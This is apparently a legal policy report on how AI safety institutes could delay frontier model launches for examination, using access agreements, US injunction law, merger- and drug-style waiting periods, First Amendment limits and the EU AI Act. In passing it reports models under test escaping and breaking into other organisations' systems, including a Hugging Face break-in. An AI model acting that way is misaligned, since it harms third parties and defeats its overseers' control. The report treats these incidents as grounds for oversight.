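The US federal rule requires claimants to provide security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. It exempts the federal government and its agencies. Without a bond, a defendant generally can't recover its losses from a wrongful injunction, so CAISI could obtain an order at little financial risk. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would not be exempt, and a bond of $54 million could end its claim. An access agreement could limit the security to a small fixed sum, though a judge might not accept the limit.

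### John Bolton's book

The US government sought money from Frank Snepp after publication, but it tried to stop John Bolton's book from coming out. Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018 and signed agreements not to disclose classified information and to submit certain writings for review. He left in September 2019 and had a book deal within two months.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's order in *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), Bolton submitted his manuscript in December 2019 and spent about four months making changes requested by the reviewing official, Ellen Knight. On 27 April 2020 she told him she no longer considered it to contain classified material, but he also needed written authorisation, which he didn't receive. On 8 June a White House lawyer wrote that the book still contained classified information.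 By then Bolton had sent the final text to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, without telling the government.

The government sued on 16 June and asked for an emergency order the next day, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. Bolton* (2020). The book was due out on 23 June. The government wanted the judge to forbid Bolton to publish without authorisation, and to order him to instruct his publisher, Simon & Schuster, to delay the book and retrieve and destroy copies already in other hands. It had not sued the publisher, but relied on the federal rule that an injunction also binds people who know of it and act together with the defendant.

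Judge Royce Lamberth refused the injunction on 20 June. He accepted that the government was likely to win, because Bolton had abandoned the review before it finished and had probably disclosed classified information. He also noted that earlier courts had upheld such reviews against free-speech objections. But he required separate proof of irreparable harm, however strong the rest of the claim, and found that an injunction could no longer prevent that harm. The publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies within the United States and thousands more abroad. Even a ban on the audiobook would achieve nothing, since one person with a copy could put the contents online.

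The book came out on 23 June. Later that year Lamberth let the government's lawsuit continue (Courthouse News, 2020), and the Justice Department dropped it in 2021.

The ruling weakens the case of a regulator that sues after a model has been widely distributed, but it doesn't suggest that an earlier suit would fail. A White House statement attributed the refusal solely to the book's wide distribution, which is a fair reading of the order. The owner of Native Khan also went to court in the last week, and he won because the race had not yet been run. The government had difficulty because Bolton had gone ahead without telling it. An access agreement should therefore require the developer to give notice, perhaps ten business days, before it releases a model or sends the weights to anyone who will distribute them.

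### After the launch

Publishing a model's weights is like shipping the books, but it takes only minutes. Once the weights are public, an order could reach only the copy on the developer's own site, and Lamberth's reasoning would apply almost word for word. The institute therefore needs its order before the upload, and it should immediately notify any platform due to host the files. A platform that knew of the order and helped the developer break it could itself be in contempt of an American court.

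A court order made after release can still be useful against a hosted model. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 under the June directive after it had been public for three days, and that the model returned worldwide on 1 July. A court could likewise order a developer to take a hosted model offline for the rest of the promised period, which would at least prevent further misuse. The UK Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016). It kept a privacy injunction in force, although the story had already appeared abroad and online, because further publication would cause further distress.

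Courts have occasionally stopped AI systems that were already in use. Perez analysed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that the system was stopped in 241 of them. Courts ordered 41 of these stops, but only 13 orders were based on private law, which includes contract.

A judge would be more reluctant to order a developer to withdraw a released model than to postpone a launch, because customers may already depend on the model. English courts assess hardship as of the day of the hearing. In *Jaggard v Sawyer* (1995), neighbours complained about a house built in breach of a promise but did not ask for an interim injunction, and the house was finished by the time of the trial. The court awarded damages and let the house stand. However, the judges had less sympathy for a defendant who knowingly hurries the work to finish it before a court can act, as a developer would by bringing its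 launch forward to avoid a hearing.

The judge could also reduce the harm to customers. Edwards let the ship finish its current loaded voyage before the ban took effect. A court might similarly bar new users at once and give existing customers a week to move back to the previous model.

### Supervision, excluded injunctions and termination

A developer would probably object that the court can't supervise the order, and this objection has some force against an order to give access. In *Epic v. Apple*, a court required Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Perez describes how Apple allowed the links but charged commission on the purchases, restricted where the links could appear and added a warning screen to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt, but only after further litigation. A developer could comply just as grudgingly with an order to admit examiners. The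 institute can avoid most of this problem by asking mainly for a ban on release, because a breach would be public. Edwards's main order against the ship's owner took only one sentence. An order against a developer would need a little more, to specify whether giving business partners access counts as release and to cover the same model under another name.

The contract may also exclude injunctions. Film contracts commonly do this, so a writer in a dispute with a studio can claim money but can't hold up the film. If a public body signed a clearly worded clause of this kind, a judge would probably enforce it and limit the body to damages. A clause that only limits or excludes damages doesn't rule out an injunction. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a cap on damages can make an injunction more appropriate, because the claimant would otherwise not be properly compensated.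 An institute can therefore accept a limit on the developer's financial liability, but it should refuse any clause that makes money its only remedy.

Termination is the hardest objection to meet, because a court will not normally hold a developer to a promise after the date the contract ends it. In the earlier example of seven days' notice, an injunction would lapse on day 10. The hearing can come in time, as the owner of Native Khan got his order three days after he applied. Announcing an early launch doesn't end the contract either, because under English law a breach normally ends a contract only if the other side chooses to treat it as over.

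The better answer is a promise that survives termination. One of Bolton's agreements bound him until the government released him in writing, and in *P v D* (2016) the English Court of Appeal upheld an injunction enforcing an employee's promise that applied after the job ended. A clause that keeps an access agreement in force for models already submitted would work the same way, provided it covers the ban on release. Without such a clause, a court would have no contractual basis for stopping a launch on day 11.

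## When a statute requires the wait: court orders and constitutional limits

A developer can terminate a contract but not a statutory duty to wait, which would still apply on day 11. The United States had no such duty for frontier models in autumn 2026. Perez found in October that Congress had not given anyone a dedicated power to halt an AI system, and that state AI laws instead required companies to report, assess or disclose risks.

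Suppose Congress forbade developers to release a frontier model until a 30-day examination had ended, and the developer in the hypothetical case announced on day 3 that it would launch the next day. The launch would break the law, but a federal judge would not necessarily have to stop it. American judges treat an injunction as one of several ways to enforce a statute, and they normally decide for themselves whether to issue one. Congress can remove that discretion, but only if the statute does so very clearly.

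### A dam, a department store and a bombing range

The best-known statute to leave judges no choice is the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). A federal agency had half built the Tellico Dam in Tennessee when a biologist found a new species of fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river it would flood. The Act required federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not jeopardise endangered species or destroy their critical habitat. By 1978 the government had spent more than $110 million and had little left to do except close the gate. The Court still stopped the project, reasoning that Congress had already given endangered species priority, so judges could not weigh the fish against the money. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the Act, and the dam opened that year.

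Firm-sounding language had not led to the same result in *Hecht v. Bowles* (1944). A Washington department store had broken wartime price controls through honest mistakes, which it was already correcting. The price-control statute said that a court "shall" grant an injunction "or other order" against a violator. The Supreme Court held that "other order" allowed something milder than an injunction, and that Congress would have spoken more plainly if it had meant to end judges' traditional discretion.

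The closest precedent to a missed AI examination is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). During training off Puerto Rico, Navy pilots dropped bombs into the sea, sometimes by accident. Federal water-pollution law required a permit for this, and the Navy had never applied for one. The trial judge found that the bombs had not harmed the water, ordered the Navy to apply, and let the training continue in the meantime. An appeals court thought the missing permit obliged him to stop the bombing. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the statute also provided for fines and criminal penalties and its purpose was to protect the water, not the permit process. The Navy had applied in December 1979 and still had no permit when the Court ruled in April 1982.

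Until the 1982 ruling, some lower courts had insisted on an injunction whenever someone began an activity without first taking a step that a statute required, according to *Supreme Court Declares Injunctions Optional for FWPCA Violations*. A developer would cite the ruling to argue that the purpose of an AI statute is public safety, that three days of tests had found no danger, and that a fine would be enough. The institute could answer that the Navy could still get its permit while the training went on, whereas a judge who refused to stop the launch would cancel the examination rather than postpone it.

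Two later rulings make it harder to argue that a violation by itself justifies an injunction. In *Monsanto v. Geertson* (2010), the Agriculture Department had allowed farmers to plant a genetically engineered alfalfa without first completing a detailed environmental assessment. The trial judge cancelled the department's decision and banned almost all further planting (U.S. Supreme Court, 2010). The appeals court had presumed that an injunction should follow except in unusual circumstances, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Determines No Presumption for Injunctive Relief in Environmental Cases*. The Supreme Court instead required the judge to find positive grounds for an injunction. It also considered the planting ban unnecessary, since cancelling the department's decision had already made planting unlawful again.

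In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the federal labour board sought a temporary order making Starbucks reinstate workers it had fired during a union campaign. The statute let judges grant temporary orders they thought "just and proper", and some courts had applied an easier test to the board than to other claimants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the board had to meet the ordinary four-factor test for a preliminary injunction, because Congress had not clearly directed otherwise. CAISI would have to meet the same test under a statute that merely allowed it to ask for an injunction.

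The institute would still do better under a statute than under a contract. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a judge may choose among ways of enforcing a statute but may not reconsider the policy behind it. The developer could therefore argue that a fine would secure compliance, but not that the public would be better off without the waiting period.

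### Wording that would bind a judge

To make an injunction automatic, Congress would have to instruct the court as well as the developer. A suitable clause might read: "If a developer has released a covered model before the examination period ends, or is about to do so, the court shall forbid its release until the period ends. The court shall not require proof of irreparable harm or weigh the hardship to the developer." The clause should not add "or other appropriate relief", because those words would let the court choose a remedy other than an injunction, the same discretion that benefited the department store.

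It would also help to include a purpose clause saying that the statute aims "to ensure that examiners test every covered model before release", because any early launch defeats that aim. If the stated aim is only "to protect the public from dangerous AI", the developer can argue, as the Navy did, that it caused no harm. The statute should also say that fines are in addition to an injunction, so that a judge can't treat them as a substitute.

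Congress could instead remove only irreparable harm, the most difficult of the four factors to prove. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks a court to delay a merger, the statute tells the judge to consider the agency's chance of success and the public interest, and courts have not required the agency to prove irreparable harm. A similar statute for AI models would still let a judge refuse an order in an unusual case, for example if hospitals needed the new model to repair software that criminals were already attacking.

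If Congress preferred an automatic injunction, it could handle such emergencies with a written exemption. The water-pollution statute allowed the president to exempt a federal facility for up to a year if the country's paramount interests required it, and required the president to report each exemption to Congress. An AI statute could give a named official a similar power to shorten the wait.

### Thirty days before a merger

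US merger law has imposed a duty to wait without a power to refuse since 1976. Before then, the government often learned of a merger too late and had to ask a court to separate companies that had already combined their factories and staff. The procedure for most large deals now works as follows:

1. Both companies notify the FTC and the Justice Department, pay a fee and submit documents about the deal. They may not complete it yet.
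2. A 30-day clock starts once the agencies have both completed filings. For a cash offer made directly to shareholders, the period is 15 days.
3. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may complete the deal when the period ends. They don't need anyone's approval.
4. If the deal worries officials, they can ask for more information before the period ends. This "second request" extends the wait, normally until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, and collecting the documents often takes months.
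5. If officials still object, they must ask a federal court to stop the deal. Unless a judge does so, the companies may go ahead.

A company that completes a deal early owes a civil penalty for each day of the violation. The FTC last raised the maximum in January 2025, to $53,088 a day. Companies can also break the rule by starting to act as one business before the period ends. In 2014 Flakeboard and SierraPine, two makers of wood panels, agreed to pay $3.8 million in penalties after closing a mill and moving its customers during the wait. Flakeboard also gave up $1.15 million in profits.

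The daily penalty would not deter a frontier developer for long. Launching 27 days early would bring about $1.4 million in penalties, against the $54 million in extra profit assumed earlier. The court's powers matter more. If a company has not substantially complied with the notification rules or a second request, the judge must extend the waiting period until it does (the statute says "shall"), and has discretion ("may") to order compliance and grant other relief.

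That provision would solve the problem of a developer withholding its helpful-only model until day 25. The examiner could apply to the court, which would have to extend the wait until the model arrived. The "substantial" standard also protects the developer, because one missing spreadsheet would not delay a launch. But merger officials can sue when the wait ends, because existing antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. An AI examiner that found a dangerous model on day 29 might have no similar law to enforce. Without a law against releasing such a model, it could only publish a warning or try to persuade the developer.

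### Drugs, where silence means no

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, and get its approval. Sale remains unlawful without that approval even if the FDA misses its own target date, which for a new compound is usually ten months after it accepts the application. A merger, by contrast, can go ahead if officials do nothing.

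The rule for drugs was once closer to the one for mergers. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She was still asking for data in late 1961, when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. The next year Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a drug could be sold.

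Kelsey held up the drug for more than a year without formally rejecting it. Her delay prevented a disaster, but an examiner could delay a harmless model the same way. That is the reason for the short deadline, suggested earlier, for examiners to name what is missing.

Requiring approval protects the public more than a fixed wait does, but it is harder to apply to AI. A drug company can test a fixed compound for a stated disease, while a frontier model has many uses and changes often. An authority would need a standard for "safe enough" and many more examiners than CAISI had in 2026. Slow reviews would delay safe models too. Approval also gives officials more discretion over what the public may see, which makes it more vulnerable to the free-speech objection discussed below.

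### Security agreements with foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, may review a foreign company's proposed purchase of an American business for national security risks. The president can block the deal, but more often the committee and the companies negotiate a national security agreement. The buyer might promise to keep customer data in the United States, appoint an approved security officer or let an outside auditor inspect its systems.

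The companies sign this document like a contract, but the government can enforce it without relying on contract law. Since December 2024 the committee has been able to impose a penalty for each violation of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. In some cases it can use the value of the company's stake instead. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction and require the company to report future deals for five years. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking an agreement it signed in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent some unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported it promptly.

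The committee's regulations also allow an agreement to set liquidated damages, based on a reasonable assessment of the harm to national security that a breach could cause. An AI safety institute would find that useful because American courts are stricter about agreed sums.

Congress could use the same design for access agreements. CAISI and a developer would negotiate the details, such as which checkpoint to test and how many staff will answer questions, and the statute would authorize penalties and court orders for any breach. This would remove most of the doubts about consideration, authority and intention to be bound, though an injunction still wouldn't be automatic.

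Foreign buyers sign these agreements because the president might otherwise block their deals. A developer needs nobody's permission to release a model, so it has less reason to sign. One solution would be a statute that requires a wait of, say, 60 days before the release of any frontier model and lets CAISI cut the wait to 30 days for a developer that has signed an agreement and kept to it.

### Is releasing a model speech?

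A developer that disliked the statute could challenge it under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Its argument would run like this:

1. Releasing a model is speech.
2. A law that forbids release until officials have had time to examine the model is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.
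3. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid.
4. So a court should strike down the waiting period unless the government can meet an exceptionally high standard.

Premise 1 is uncertain, and the Supreme Court has never decided it. In the 1990s, graduate student Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court treated the program's source code (the version people write and read) as protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected, but accepted that national security can outweigh the protection if the government shows that the harms are real, not conjectural.

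The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, argues that the same concerns apply to frontier models. Writing about the June 2026 export-control directive, EFF accepted that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules but objected to restrictions that officials impose without clear and fair standards. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) reach the narrower conclusion that they expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, because people don't use billions of numbers to express ideas to one another. They compare the weights to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads.

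The objection is weaker for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Users of a hosted model never receive its code or weights, so the developer looks more like a company starting a service than an author publishing a text. It would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, or that users have a right to receive them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. A developer that publishes weights has a stronger argument because it is distributing a file, as Bernstein wanted to, but open-weight releases are also the ones that most need a wait.

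A statute can reduce the conflict by leaving developers free to write and talk about a model while they wait to release it. They could publish research papers, describe test results or criticise the examiners, and would have to withhold only the working system.

### Is a waiting period a prior restraint?

Even if release is speech, the government can argue that a fixed waiting period is not the kind of restraint courts distrust. Courts usually worry that an official will read a work and forbid it because of its message. A pure duty to wait gives no official the power to forbid a release, and the same 30 days apply to every frontier model.

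The Supreme Court has upheld a permit system with a similar timetable. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), people who wanted to hold rallies for marijuana legalisation challenged a rule that required a permit for any event of more than 50 people and gave officials up to 28 days to decide. The Court accepted the rule because officials applied it to every large event, whatever its subject. A developer could answer that Chicago was allocating limited park space, whereas releasing one model doesn't prevent the release of another.

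A system that lets officials refuse permission needs stronger procedural safeguards if the refusal depends on content. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedure was too slow and put the burden on him. The Court held that a state may require films to be submitted, but the censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to ban a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected. Mark and Scher add clear standards for approval to this list. For an AI statute, that would mean publishing the capability thresholds, allowing perhaps ten days for a decision after the tests end, and requiring the authority, not the developer, to go to court to extend the hold.

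It is hard to say whether safety tests depend on content, because an examiner measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer, but often does so by reading its answers. Mark and Scher think a court could treat a rule against answering questions about bioweapons as a restriction on content. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies if the rule is content-neutral, the interest must be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

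*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) is the most useful recent decision for the government. Congress had banned American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent sold it. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting users' data did not depend on what the videos contained. It upheld the law unanimously. A 30-day wait is much milder than a ban, though a developer would point out that the ruling concerned a company under a foreign adversary's control. The statute's trigger will affect whether a court considers it content-neutral. A trigger based on computing power, or on a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, is much easier to defend as neutral than one based on "harmful misinformation".

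If a court treated the wait as a classic prior restraint, the government would probably need evidence of serious and imminent harm. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart, who voted with the majority, wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge found enough danger to block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. The break-in at Hugging Face ten months later gave the government an incident to cite, though it happened during internal testing, not after a release.

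The risk of irreversible publication can also favour the government. The State Department had told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for making guns with a 3D printer, and the company sought an injunction to put them back online while its lawsuit continued. The appeals court refused in 2016, giving weight to the national-security interest without deciding the free-speech question, according to Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*. The court reasoned that if it allowed publication and the company later lost, the files would still be online, whereas if the company had to wait and later won, it could publish then. The same reasoning would apply to a developer seeking to upload a model's weights on day 4.

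As of December 2026, no court had decided whether a law may delay the release of a frontier model. Under these precedents, a fixed 30-day wait would probably survive a challenge for hosted models and would have a reasonable chance of surviving one for open-weight models. An unlimited power to refuse release, with no published standards or prompt hearing, would be the most likely to be struck down.

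### Suing in time

A developer would also have to challenge the statute early. In 2026 Minnesota passed a law that fines companies up to $500,000 per violation if their AI tools let users create fake nude images of real people. xAI asked a federal judge to suspend it. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused in September because the company had not shown irreparable harm and the balance of harms strongly favoured the state. He left the First Amendment question for later, although the US Justice Department had supported xAI.

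The company waited almost three months to sue, and the judge counted that delay against its claim of irreparable harm. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises him for this. Courts have often treated even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so another judge might disagree. Still, a developer is safer suing when the waiting law takes effect than three days into an examination. A regulator can also lose by delaying. In the Puerto Rico case, the trial judge counted the residents' slowness in suing as a reason not to stop the bombing.

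### Can a developer sign the objection away?

The First Amendment objection is much weaker if the developer has promised to wait. The Supreme Court enforced Frank Snepp's promise to submit his writings for review, despite his argument that it violated his right to free speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a political source anonymity, then named him. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from his claim, because they had chosen to restrict what they could publish.

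But courts don't enforce every such promise. In *Overbey v. Baltimore* (2019), a woman settled a police-brutality claim against the city and agreed not to speak about it. A federal appeals court refused to enforce that promise because the public had a strong interest in hearing about police misconduct. An access agreement that delayed a release for 30 days would be easier to defend than one that also barred the developer from discussing the government's findings.

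The developer must also have had a genuine choice. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence contractors if it refused. Anthropic did refuse, but a signature under that threat would have been poor evidence of consent. The government has a stronger case when it offers something related to the promise, such as classified threat information in exchange for secure testing. An agreement should state that the developer had legal advice, knows it is postponing a release that the First Amendment may protect, and accepts a court order as a remedy.

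### Notice and a chance to reply

Constitutional due process normally requires the government to tell people why it intends to take something from them, and to hear their answer, before it acts. A statute that imposes the same wait on every developer doesn't require a separate hearing for each one, but an order that singles out a particular model probably requires a hearing for its developer. Mark and Scher consider the due-process risk of an approval system small, but recommend that the statute define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

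Hegseth carried out his threat, and the lawsuit that followed produced the most detailed ruling so far on how much process the government owes a frontier developer. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the supply-chain statute. Unless there is real urgency, the government must give a company notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. A general reference to national security did not justify skipping these steps.

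The case concerned government contracts, not the release of a model, but its facts show why a chance to reply is useful. The department's four-page justification relied mainly on a fear that Anthropic could switch off or alter its models during a military operation. If asked, Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to those models once the department has installed them. An authority that proposed to hold a model could make a similar technical mistake, for instance by testing it without the filters that the public version will have. The ruling on retaliation also matters, because officials might extend the examination of a company's model after its chief executive had criticised them. The company could then use their messages and public statements as evidence that safety was a pretext.

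The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave Anthropic no chance to reply in advance, and its legal basis was disputed. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority plausible but the facts murky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because the export rules cover the release of technology and someone who types a question into a hosted model never sees the technology itself. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The models became available again without a court ruling on the legal basis. Such challenges are difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, leaving mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials had no authority at all.

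Urgency can justify acting first and hearing the company afterwards. The standard example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. The same would probably apply if a developer were going to upload a dangerous open-weight model the next morning. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the authority could still order the model withdrawn after a short hearing. A statute that required 30 days' notice of every release would avoid most emergencies. The authority could send its concerns on day 20, receive the developer's answer on day 25 and decide by day 30.

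A developer that wins only on procedural grounds may still be unable to release its model. In several cases that Judge Lin discussed, including one decided in August 2026 about the Chinese sensor maker Hesai, an appeals court found that officials had failed to give proper notice but left their decision in force while they corrected the mistake. Judge Lin cancelled the order against Anthropic because it was also wrong in substance. If an authority had good safety grounds for holding a model but failed to disclose them, a court could send the order back for a proper hearing and keep the model off the market until then.

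## The EU AI Act: evaluation powers, fines and market restrictions

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/1689, lets the European Commission demand access to a frontier model, fine its developer and have the model taken off the EU market. The United States had no statute of this kind in autumn 2026. But the Act does not require developers to wait for a model to be examined before releasing it in the EU. Procedural rules from July 2026 might let the Commission stop a particular release in advance, but it is not known to have tried, and a court might find that part of the rules invalid.

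### Documents, tests, measures and fines

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act's main amendments, made in July 2026, left Articles 91 to 93 unchanged.

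The European Commission's mildest power is to request documents. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can ask a developer for the technical documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance, and it sets the deadline.

*Article 92* of the AI Act gives the European Commission the access right. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The request must include reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines for refusal.

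The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, describes this access in much more detail. The Commission may ask for the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the examiners did. The rules don't mention a helpful-only model, but they forbid constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, and a model's refusals to answer the examiners' questions are arguably such a constraint.

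The AI Office can test the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. When judging the experts' independence, the Commission must consider any contract they had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research and METR, which made agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, might therefore have difficulty qualifying in 2027.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't attach that condition to a restriction, withdrawal or recall, so a developer can't block those requests simply by refusing the evaluation.

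A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. For instance, if a developer committed to give the AI Office 30 days with each new model before release, the decision could oblige that developer alone to wait. The commitment would have to be voluntary, but a developer might offer it to avoid a harsher measure.

Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

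- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer;
- refuses access for an evaluation;
- ignores a measure requested under Article 93.

The Commission doesn't have to show that a model harmed anyone before requesting a measure under Article 93. The measure resembles an injunction in what it requires, but the sanction for ignoring it is a fine, not punishment for contempt of court.

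### No duty to wait

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, but the developer runs the tests and decides when it has done enough. The Act does not require the developer to delay release until the AI Office has run its own tests.

Lawmakers probably left this out on purpose, because the same Act imposes waits elsewhere. High-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment, must go through a conformity assessment before sale, which in certain cases an outside body carries out. A company that wants to test some of these systems in real-world conditions must first submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the company can generally begin, unless national law requires express approval.

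It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model before release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can, but Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market, which the Act defines as its first supply in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for this work before then.

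The Commission has reasonable answers. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and the Act's preamble calls for evaluations before a model first reaches the market. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a model's life begins with its main training run and that it remains the same model after any later training by the same developer. On that view, the AI Office could ask to see an upgraded version of a model already on sale in the EU before the upgrade is released. A model trained from scratch would be a harder case. The guidelines don't bind the EU courts, which had not ruled on the question by December 2026.

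The same question arises over the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. A model's escape hardly fits that definition, even if it leads to a break-in at a real company.

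### What the AI Office learns before a launch

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a training run will use 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate over 100 days. It crosses the threshold on day 20, so the notice is due by day 34, more than two months before training ends. The developer will usually know the size of the run before it starts, so the notice should come earlier. But the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the AI Office learns that a powerful model is coming but not what it can do.

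The Code of Practice requires developers that have signed its safety chapter to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must include their test results, any reports from outside evaluators, the safeguards, and their reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. If the office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, so the office may not see the full results until three weeks after the model's release.

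Signatories also promise not to release a model if they find its risks unacceptable. This is the closest the Code comes to a power to block a release, but the developer exercises it over its own model. A developer that hasn't signed can show compliance with Article 55 in another way and doesn't have to provide this particular report.

### Stopping a launch in advance

Article 5(3) of the July 2026 procedural rules allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This power is the closest EU law comes to an interim injunction against a release. To use it, the Commission must show both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement (evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act).

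The second condition is difficult to meet because releasing an unexamined model is not a breach. If the Commission had requested access and the developer had refused, the refusal could count as the infringement. In the hypothetical case, if the developer cuts off the examiners when it launches on day 4, it breaches the decision that entitled them to 30 days. If it lets them keep testing while the public uses the model, it may not have committed any breach, unless the decision required the 30 days to fall before release.

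The provision may also be invalid. A developer would argue that the Commission can't give itself such a power. The Commission adopted the rules under two clauses of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. In a 2014 case about a European job-search network, the EU's Court of Justice held that implementing rules may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. By contrast, the EU legislature itself granted the Commission's interim powers in current competition law and in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

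The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's supply. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to end competition infringements implied a power to order interim measures, although the regulation didn't mention one. That is a good precedent, and the Commission might well win, but a developer ordered to delay a launch would have a serious argument in court.

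### A refusal, week by week

Suppose the AI Office wants to examine a hosted frontier model and the developer refuses. The rules set only a few of the time limits, so most of the periods below are assumptions based on the Commission moving quickly.

1. **Week 0:** The Commission requests information under Article 91 and allows three weeks for the answer.
2. **Week 3:** The answer omits important test results. The AI Office takes two weeks to consult the AI Board and prepare a decision.
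3. **Week 5:** The Commission requests access through an interface within two weeks.
4. **Week 7:** The developer refuses, and releases the model in the EU the next day.
5. **Week 11:** The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
6. **Week 14:** The reply arrives, and the Commission takes six weeks to reach a decision.
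7. **Week 20:** The Commission fines the developer, 13 weeks after the release.

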